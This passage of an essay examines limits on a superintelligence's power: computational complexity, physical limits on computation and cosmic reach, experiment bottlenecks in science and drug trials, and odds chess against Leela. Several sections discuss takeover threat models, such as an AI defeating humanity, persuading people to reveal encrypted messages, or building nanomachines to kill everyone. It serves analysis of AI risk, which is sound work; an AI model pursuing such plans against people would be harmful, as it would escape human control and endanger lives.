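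These classes usually describe the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps on the worst lists but usually closer to n log₂ n. For a million items, that means a trillion steps in the worst case and about 20 million in the usual one. Designers of secret codes need problems that are hard in the average case too, because a code that was hard to break for only a few keys would protect almost nobody.

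### Is P different from NP?

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, meaning that some NP problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000. A practical method for solving every NP problem would break most online security and in effect solve the other six prize problems, according to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*. Computers can check a formal proof quickly, so such a method would also let them quickly find any proof of reasonable length.

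AI has not settled whether P equals NP. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), last checked on 21 November, lists solutions announced that year to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and to a problem about the flow of fluids, but none to P versus NP. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, predicted that neither people nor machines would settle it in the writer's lifetime. A proof that P and NP differ must rule out every possible fast method, including bizarre ones that don't seem to search for anything, and the writer sees no viable approach.

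The post also pointed to a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved by then and the prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records the announcement on 20 November of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes that point look weaker. A commenter had already objected that Turing ruled out infinitely many methods with one short proof, and suggested that AI might combine ideas from fields that no single person has mastered.

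Settling whether P equals NP might change less in practice than the prize suggests. If they are equal, the fastest method might still take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size n, which is too many even when n is small. If they differ, many ordinary cases will still be easy. The blog's writer thinks we already live in "Optiland", where AI and other advances provide most of the benefits of P = NP while secret codes stay unbroken.

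### How much computing could the universe do?

The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out how fast any computer could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applies this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all the energy in its mass:

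E = mc² ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so 2E/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The number of states the matter can be in also limits the computer's memory, to about 10³¹ bits for a volume of one litre. Lloyd stresses that computers may never reach these limits. In a real laptop, almost all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles.

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd extended the calculation to everything that could have affected us since the Big Bang. It could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. By his generous estimate, all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

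If testing each possibility takes just one operation, these figures give the largest search that each computer could finish by trying everything:

| Computer | Operations | Largest search |
|---|---|---|
| All human-made computers up to about 2001 | 2 × 10³¹ | About 104 bits |
| One ideal kilogram for a second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | About 168 bits |
| One ideal kilogram for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | About 193 bits |
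| The universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | About 399 bits |

The party with 400 guests is therefore at the limit of what the whole universe could have computed. Lloyd's estimate is rough enough that 400 guests might be just possible, but 410 would take about a thousand times longer.

A quantum computer can search over n bits in about 2^(n/2) steps, using a method by Lov Grover. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) showed that a quantum search needs about that many steps if the problem has no structure to exploit. A 400-bit search would take about 2^200 steps, which Lloyd's ideal one-kilogram computer could finish in about 94 years at one operation per step. But quantum search only doubles the number of bits within reach, so a blind search over 800 bits would again need about as many steps as the universe could have performed.

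Lloyd's speed limit is less secure than its precise figures suggest. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described theoretical systems that compute arbitrarily fast with a given amount of energy. He argued that a real speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast information can travel. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still uses the energy limit, and notes that quantum computers reach it if only the energy used to apply their logical operations is counted. The dispute hardly affects blind search, because even if Lloyd's figure were too low by a factor of 10³⁰, correcting it would add only about 100 bits to what such a search could cover.

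### Does complexity keep AI weak?

If every reasoner can solve hard problems only up to about the same size, extra intelligence might be worth very little. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used an argument like this against an intelligence explosion. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs it as a chain of premises. Most important tasks are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals can, it gains only slightly more from doing so, and these small gains never add up to much.

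Gwern thinks every step of this argument is weak. First, agents rarely need a method that solves every case perfectly. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, but people have found the exact answer for one set of 85,900 places. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, is NP-hard in standard mathematical models, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Natural proteins are probably easier than the worst case, since evolution favours ones that fold reliably.

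An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes stuck to the floor. Agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ enormously in speed and skill. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than those humans evolved.

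Small advantages can also decide contests. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best and win 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation assumes no draws, although top players often draw, and 94% is already a large advantage. But smaller advantages also add up over many games. A player who wins 55% of games would win about 59% of five-game matches and 84% of 101-game matches.

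Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and argues that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That is too strong. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong post defending Gwern's view, replied that a problem's class is still good evidence of how hard it is, especially when considering the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. By contrast, the investor Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that complexity is a sturdier basis than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can do. He may well be right, but complexity measures problems, and finding out how much better one solver is than another requires comparing the solvers.

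lazygraduatestudent, a pseudonymous commenter who studies complexity theory, replied in more detail, accepting most of Gwern's objections but arguing that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. One is working out who would win from a random position in the board game Go if both sides played perfectly. Even a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not be able to do this. But an AI doesn't need to solve Go to beat every human player decisively, because people find Go hard too.

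The two also disagreed about whether people could understand a superintelligence. The commenter argued that a person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any computation, so it may be better to picture a superintelligence as a very fast human than as a god. Gwern replied that a notepad is no substitute for another hundred billion neurons. Gwern similarly wrote in the essay that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks. Both could be right. The commenter was describing what is possible in principle, but a person who needed a million years to follow a plan could not use that understanding to stop it.

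### Limits that matter in practice

The halting problem and Wolpert's theorems apply only to an agent that claims to answer every question infallibly. Engineers do useful work without a perfect checker for programs, and so could a superintelligence. The limits on search apply to a real agent whenever it needs an exact answer to a large problem with no useful structure. Such problems may be rare in nature, and Gwern and lazygraduatestudent disagree about how often they come up, but people can create them on purpose.

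Secret codes are the clearest case. The commenter argued that people could probably use them to stop even a superintelligence from reading their messages, if the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. Gwern replied that spies usually go around codes instead of breaking them, for example by bugging a computer or listening to its keyboard. The commenter then proposed two simple machines, joined by a wire, that could only edit and encrypt text. An AI would need physical access to one of the machines to read those messages. This limits the AI's power in a way that people could use to protect themselves, but it would not stop the AI from persuading one of them to reveal the messages.

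## What do the laws of physics let an agent do, and how far could it reach?

Chaos, proofs and secret codes limit what an agent can find out. In the physics-limited version of the near-omnipotence claim, an agent with enough knowledge could do anything that the laws of physics allow within its light cone. Physicists and philosophers have worked out in some detail what those laws allow and how far an agent could reach. The details matter because many things are physically possible that no particular agent could ever get done.

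### From knowledge to power

In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that knowledge leads to power. Physicists mostly try to predict what will happen next, but Deutsch asks which transformations anyone could bring about. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a machine could perform it. By this definition, it is possible to turn hydrogen into gold but not to run a machine forever without fuel.

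Deutsch argues that anything the laws of nature allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. Suppose no known law forbids a task, but some obstacle keeps getting in the way. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or wealth, somebody might overcome it. If the obstacle would remain no matter what anyone knew, its persistence would itself be a law of nature, and the task would be impossible.

Deutsch's claim that people can do anything physics allows if they have the right knowledge is close to being true by definition. The blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that he is only saying people can solve a problem if they know how, and replies that the important point is that nothing else stands in the way. That is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone can get the knowledge. For example, typing in the key to an encrypted message takes seconds, so reading the message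 is possible in Deutsch's sense, but finding the key by blind search could take more steps than the whole universe has had time for. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) adds that a possible task may never be performed, because nobody may ever build a machine for it.

Deutsch also thinks that knowledge could replace most other kinds of wealth. Someone could presumably translate any instructions that human engineers can follow into a program for robots with human-like hands, and those robots could build other robots. He calls a machine that could be programmed to do every possible task a universal constructor. Its owner would need little except instructions, so wealth would "consist almost entirely of knowledge". AISafety.info describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence controls a fully automated economy that copies itself across the Earth and then the solar system. In such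 a world, knowledge would turn directly into power. But nobody has built a universal constructor, and one would still need energy and raw materials.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which predicts that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He thinks the route research takes makes little difference in the end, because tools and understanding keep improving until even a neglected technology takes only a tiny effort to develop. He calls the end point "technological maturity", when productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable.

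He names two ways the conjecture could fail. A technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might never develop it even though they could. The conjecture also has no deadline. A civilisation that took a million years to cure every disease would satisfy it as well as one that took ten. It therefore gives some support to the view that the limit on power is very high, but almost none to the view that a single machine would soon reach that limit.

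### What "possible" leaves out

When Deutsch calls a task possible, he assumes its materials and energy are already supplied. If whoever performs the task must also find the materials, he calls it "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. A superintelligence on a server, with no control over anything outside it, would face only pharaonic tasks.

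The price can be steep even when no law stands in the way. To turn one kilogram of hydrogen into two kilograms of gold, an agent must supply at least the energy equivalent of the extra kilogram:

E = (2 − 1) × c² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.

Humanity uses roughly that much in an hour or two, and Deutsch presumes that no machine could get close to this minimum.

His definition also leaves out opponents. He describes a machine by the effect it would have if it and its materials formed a closed system, where nobody could interfere. Suppose two agents want to turn the same asteroid into different things. Physics permits either result, but they can't both succeed, and we can't tell from Deutsch's principle which of them will. Defeating humanity is also a contest, so supporting the human-relative version of the claim requires evidence about contests as well as a list of possible technologies.

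### The part of the universe within reach

Even a technologically mature civilisation could affect only a small part of what it can see. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. The limit exists because space is expanding. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between widely separated galaxies will, in the long run, double every 12 billion years. A light beam will then pass only half as many galaxies in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total it can pass is therefore finite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

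Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. The affectable share of the observable volume is therefore (16.5/46.4)³ ≈ 0.045, so we could never affect more than 5% of the galaxies we can observe.

| Present distance from Earth | What an agent leaving now at the speed of light could do |
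|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 billion light years | Go there and come back |
| Up to 16.5 billion light years | Get there, but not return from the outer part |
| Up to 46.4 billion light years | See it from Earth already, as it was in the past |
| Up to 79.4 billion light years | See it eventually, by travelling towards it first |

Slower travel greatly shrinks the reachable region. A spacecraft that averaged 10% of the speed of light would get a tenth as far as light, and so could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. Delay matters much less. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or one in 5 billion of the total, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster.

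The same limit applies to recovering the past. Ord notes that most information about events well inside our past light cone is lost in practice, because the light from them reached us too early and nothing preserved it. Any light that escaped into space from the medieval farmer's meal is now more than 700 light years away. No agent that sets out today can catch up with it, so an agent could observe it only if something out there reflected a little of it back.

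The light-cone limit rules out the literal version of near-omnipotence. It hardly affects the human-relative version, since an agent that could reach 20 billion galaxies would still have vastly greater reach than humans, who have so far walked only on Earth and the Moon.

### Signal delay on Earth

The speed of light would also matter on Earth if minds became fast enough. Opposite sides of the planet are about 20,000 km apart along the surface, and light covers that distance in 0.067 seconds. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, the delay would seem to last more than 18 hours, and a reply would take another 18. A message to the Moon would seem to take 15 days, and one to Mars almost six years even when the planets are at their closest.

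The delay would seem shorter at the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an illustration in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A signal would then seem to take about 11 minutes to reach the other side of the world. Bostrom imagines a mind at this speed watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. But a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, so the fall would seem to last about 75 minutes.

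Signal delay also limits how large a fast mind can be. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* compares electronics with brains, in which signals travel at 120 metres per second or less. If any two parts of a system must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can occupy only about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. But an electronic system that thought a million times faster, and needed its replies a million times sooner, would have only 10 nanoseconds for each exchange and could be at most 1.5 metres across.

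A very fast AI spread around the world might therefore work more like a company whose offices communicate by letter than like a single mind. The LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* argues that news from distant machines would be out of date by the time it arrived, and that such minds would turn inwards and lose interest in space. A commenter replied that thinking fast is no reason to leave the universe's resources unused. The commenter has the better argument, because an agent could send out copies that shared its goals and did not need to wait for orders.

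Signal delay would not protect people much either, because a person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a flash of light, three times as long as a signal needs to travel halfway round the planet.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They use "exploratory engineering", which means working out designs that fit known physics and that people might plausibly build one day. Bostrom recommends a similar method as arguably the best available for judging future technologies, though he grants that it will not always give a clear answer.

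Armstrong and Sandberg make two general assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so this implies that people will be able to build self-replicating machines and AI. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, which makes very large projects manageable because machines can build more machines.

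The energy for their project comes from a swarm of solar collectors made out of the planet Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. On these figures, the first square kilometre would lift enough material in five years to make about 670 more. Repeating that growth six or seven times would use up the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

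The swarm would then power the launches. In the design of theirs that uses the most energy, two 15-tonne fusion-powered probes would leave for each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Launching them all would take about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which the swarm could supply in six hours. Nearly all of each probe's mass is for slowing it down on arrival. The replicator, the part that lands and starts building, weighs 30 grams.

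That weight is the least certain number in the calculation. Armstrong and Sandberg justify it by comparison with living things, such as an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into an oak. They also cite a detailed engineering design from 1980 for a 500-tonne replicator. Using that weight would turn the six hours into 11,400 years, which is still brief by astronomical standards and short enough for their argument. But because the six-hour figure depends on a guess about weight, it is a poor measure of what a superintelligence could do.

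Their rocket calculations also show that something can be physically possible but impractical. Nuclear fission could in principle slow the same 30 grams from 99% of the speed of light, but the probe would have to weigh 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg at launch, more than Jupiter.

Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a machine fits known physics than to say when, how or whether anyone could build it. They also assume that all of humanity wants the project, so nobody tries to stop it. Their paper is mainly about why we see no aliens. Probes travelling at half the speed of light from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago. We may see no aliens because technological life is very rare, or because the engineering is harder than the theory suggests. The second explanation would count against the physics-limited version of the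 claim.

Growth like this cannot stay exponential for long. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom points out that if an agent spreads no faster than light, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Doubling the time therefore multiplies its resources by at most eight. By contrast, anything that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty.

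### Energy and waste heat

Ord estimates that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts. The sunlight reaching Earth carries more than 10,000 times as much power, and the Sun's total output is about two billion times that of the sunlight reaching Earth. Heat could become a problem for an agent on Earth long before it ran out of energy sources.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If fusion reactors on Earth produced 1,000 times as much power as humanity uses now, they would add about a tenth to the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet would have to warm by about 2.4%, or 6 °C, to shed the extra heat. Melting ice and other knock-on effects would probably add to that warming. A superintelligence indifferent to living things might accept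 a hotter Earth, but its computers would still need cooling.

Moving into space eases the problem but doesn't remove it. A swarm at Mercury's distance that absorbed the Sun's entire output would have to reach about 360 °C to radiate the energy away, which is too hot for ordinary electronics. To stay at 27 °C, the swarm would have to be further out than Mars and have about 20 times the area. Armstrong and Sandberg also say they do not know how their machines would cool Mercury's core while taking it apart.

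Some computing also has a minimum energy requirement, because under Landauer's principle erasing one bit of information takes at least an amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Ord explains that a civilisation could therefore do far more computing with the same fuel by waiting for the universe to cool. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in 500 billion years it will be about a trillion times colder. Other researchers have questioned this plan, and Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures. Waiting that long would also be very risky for an agent with rivals.

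Much of the energy within reach may also be unusable. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread extremely thinly between the galaxies. Stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as light, but nobody knows whether a power station that works this way is practical.

### Could unknown physics widen the limits?

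All these figures assume that current physics is correct. As AISafety.info points out, a superintelligence might find gaps in it. Physicists have not yet reconciled gravity with quantum mechanics, and they do not know what makes up dark energy, the supposed cause of the universe's accelerating expansion.

But new physics can take powers away as well as add them. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, but Einstein gave physicists reason to think that nothing can outrun light. He also showed how much energy matter contains. Quantum mechanics led to transistors and lasers, but it ruled out the perfect measurements that Laplace had imagined. Until the late 1990s, most cosmologists expected the expansion of the universe to be slowing down, which would have let a traveller with enough time reach any galaxy. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion was speeding up, which implies that only a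 finite part of the universe is reachable.

A new theory must also match the old one's predictions wherever experiments have confirmed them. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, predicts almost exactly the same fall for an apple as Newton's. Any new powers would therefore most likely come from conditions that physicists have not yet tested, and an agent might need enormous energies or distances to create those conditions.

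Deutsch's principle does not help someone who hopes for new physics, because it concerns the actual laws of nature, whatever they are. Even if Einstein's theory turned out to be wrong, an undiscovered law might forbid faster-than-light travel. Deutsch adds that anyone who calls a task possible before a machine for it exists must be relying on some general principle. The fact that physicists have been wrong before is too weak a principle, since it would support every imaginable power equally.

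Some limits might survive even a deep revision of physics. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) argues that even if space and time rest on something more basic, some things will still be unable to contribute to an observation. Cosmologists also have only one universe to observe, so better detectors cannot remove the statistical uncertainty about its largest features.

Ord works out how his limits would change if the standard model of dark energy were wrong. The answer depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1, and when he wrote, measurements agreed to within about 10%. If w were above −1/3, light could eventually reach any galaxy, though most matter might have decayed before anyone arrived. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so even the most capable agent would have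 only a finite time to act.

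## How much can intelligence achieve without experiments, materials and time?

An agent that knew everything physics allows would still need materials, equipment and time to do any of it. Some critics of near-omnipotence argue that intelligence is only one input to any achievement, and that shortages of the others would soon hold a superintelligence back. This objection barely affects the physics-limited version of the claim, which has no deadline. It is a serious objection to the prediction that a superintelligence would transform the world within days of its arrival. It also affects the human-relative version whenever people could use the delay to respond.

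### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold. The AI then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better ones.

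Kelly thought very little would happen on the day after such an AI appeared. Learning how cells age takes experiments on living cells, and thinking harder doesn't make a cell's metabolism run faster. He also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

That last claim is too strong. Einstein used existing measurements to explain a discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Protein folding also fits the scenario better than Kelly's argument would suggest. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a typical natural protein without a new experiment, but it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about five decades.

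### The marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats the objection as a question of how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He adapts the question from economists, who ask how much extra output one more unit of an input would bring if the other inputs stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

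He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and factories work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
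- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems defeat detailed prediction.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can outrun light, for example.

Amodei guesses that this AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few new tools account for much of the progress in biology, and that the same people often invent several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, which a better reasoner might have noticed sooner.

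He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed as 100 years in one, because each experiment takes a minimum amount of time. A single year may be too short for even one long experiment, while a decade has room for several in a row, with thousands more running alongside them.

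### How a scarce input limits the gain

A small production function shows how this works. Let I be the amount of thinking that goes into some field of research and E the amount of experimenting, and set both to 1 today. Suppose that the output of the field is

Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/E).

Output today is then 1. If experimenting stays the same, more thinking has this effect:

| Thinking (I) | Output (Y) |
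|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

Unlimited thinking only doubles the output, and a tenfold increase already brings 82% of that gain. Doubling the number of experiments as well would raise the maximum to four times the original output.

The maximum exists because this formula makes thinking a poor substitute for experiments. If the formula were Y = √(I × E), a millionfold increase in thinking would multiply output by a thousand, and there would be no maximum. Kelly and the people he criticises disagree largely about which formula is more realistic, and the answer can differ between fields. Mathematics may be closer to the second formula, since proofs don't require experiments, while research on ageing is probably closer to the first.

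Thinking can also make each experiment more useful. If better design made every experiment yield six times as much information, E would in effect rise to 6, and the maximum in the first formula would rise from 2 to 12.

### Choosing better experiments

Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses of a chemical that will kill a bacterium, and each test takes a week. She could run all 1,000 tests at once and finish in one week. Or she could test the middle dose, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. That takes only ten tests, but she has to do them one after another, so it takes ten weeks. She could also test 31 evenly spaced doses in the first week and the 31 doses in the remaining gap in the second, for a total of 62 tests.

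If all the doses were equally likely initially, even a cleverer researcher could not guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because each test supplies at most one bit of evidence. She could need fewer tests if she already knew enough chemistry to rule out most of the doses. Intelligence therefore reduces the number of experiments mainly by making better use of what people already know, and the plan with the fewest experiments is not always the fastest.

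Some laboratories now use AI to choose each experiment and robots to carry it out. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed them in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) and found that the typical system needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler strategy, such as choosing at random. The saving tended to grow with the number of variables. These systems are far from superintelligent, so a sixfold saving is not an upper limit. But human experts would also do better than random choice, so the saving compared with them is probably smaller.

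### Replacing experiments with simulations

A computer could in principle use the equations of quantum mechanics to predict a new material's properties without any experiment, but the calculation is usually too large. Describing one electron on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, takes 10³ numbers. Electrons affect one another, so describing the ten electrons in a water molecule together takes 10³⁰ numbers, which would fill Lloyd's ideal one-litre computer.

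Researchers therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which tracks only how densely the electrons are packed at each point. Its standard versions give silicon a band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, of about 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. More elaborate methods do much better on silicon, but someone designing an unfamiliar material may not know which method to trust until they make a sample.

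Titotal, the computational physicist who disputed the story about the falling apple, has used the difficulty of such calculations to argue that even a superintelligence would need experiments to develop new technology. That seems right, but how many it would need is unclear, because a better reasoner could find better approximations, as AlphaFold did for proteins.

Titotal also investigated "diamondoid" nanomachines, tiny machines with a structure like diamond, which Yudkowsky has suggested a superintelligence might use to kill everyone. As of 2023, researchers had simulated some of the chemical steps involved, but nobody was close to building a working machine. Very few people have worked on the problem, so slow human progress is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but there are also few measurements for it to learn from. An AI might do better to start with proteins, which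 already work as tiny machines inside cells.

Existing data can also mislead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program that the company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate on past records but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A more intelligent designer might have noticed that mistake, but trying the program in a hospital is what exposed it.

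### Testing drugs on people

A drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). So far, AI has done more to shorten the work before this process than the process itself. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Getting from the target to a candidate molecule took about 18 months. In June 2025, more than four years later, researchers published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients.

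More effective drugs could make trials faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a weak drug needs 400 patients in each group, one with five times the effect needs only 16. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID within about nine months, by Amodei's count, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But a small, fast trial can miss rare side effects, and researchers can't observe a drug's effects after ten years in a six-month trial.

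Amodei suggests that simulation could soon replace some animal testing and help researchers choose doses. Trials might also need fewer volunteers if the comparison group were simulated. Regulators would first have to establish that these methods are accurate, which they can only do by comparing the results with those of real trials.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A drug that entered the regulatory process that month would normally leave it in 2033 or 2034. The early end of the forecast therefore requires either much faster trials or cures that were already far along in that process.

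### Chess with missing pieces

Experiments and trials show how much a lack of data or time can slow an agent down. Chess offers a more controlled way to measure how far skill can make up for missing resources, because one player can start without some of the pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal, then a weak club player, played the chess engine Stockfish, which started each game without a rook. Titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win.

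Stockfish is poorly suited to playing with missing pieces. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that programs of this kind choose moves as if their opponents will play perfectly, so they give up most of their attacking chances when they are behind. Leela Chess Zero, a free program, now has versions trained to start with missing pieces and beat strong but fallible humans. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating and maintaining tension matters more in such games than playing the best moves.

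The special training made a large difference. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a regular Leela network 7–3 when it started without a knight. In December a specialised network with the same handicap beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, 9.5–4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports both results. Its *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialised network had also beaten a third grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, 15–3 in an unofficial match. Anyone judging from the Navara match alone would have badly underestimated how much skill could make up for a missing knight.

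Human players do much better when they have more time. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 to the chess engine Leela despite starting each game a knight ahead. He had three minutes per game, plus two seconds per move. That same week Joel Benjamin, a former US champion with a much lower rating, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 with the same advantage. He had an hour per game, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela took only a second or two per move. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on Leela, reported both results in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

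A rook is a bigger handicap, but Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Leela played without one and still beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, 9.5–4.5. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem also played Leela with an extra rook, with 90 minutes for each game. Most were strong amateurs, and the best were international masters, one rank below grandmaster. Leela scored 22 points out of 31. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games against Leela, a typical international master would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster with an extra knight. Comparing these games with fast ones suggests that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. A player with a 600-point advantage normally scores about 97% of the points.

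Leela has also played without its queen against opponents who gave up only a knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players of fast chess, succeeded. He won 20 to 14 after Kaufman added a second per move to the original three minutes. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get worse with every extra minute its opponents have.

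So skill can make up for a lot of missing material, especially against an opponent in a hurry. That supports the human-relative version of the claim, but chess leaves out much of what would matter in a real conflict. Leela trained on huge numbers of practice games with exactly the same rules as real ones, and nobody has a simulator like that for biology or politics. The rules of chess also limit what each side can do, whereas in the real world an outnumbered agent could hide or recruit allies, and its opponents could cut off its electricity.

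Kaufman's challenge also barred players from using a chess program. With an extra rook and advice from an equally strong program, they would almost certainly have won.

### Intelligence and power

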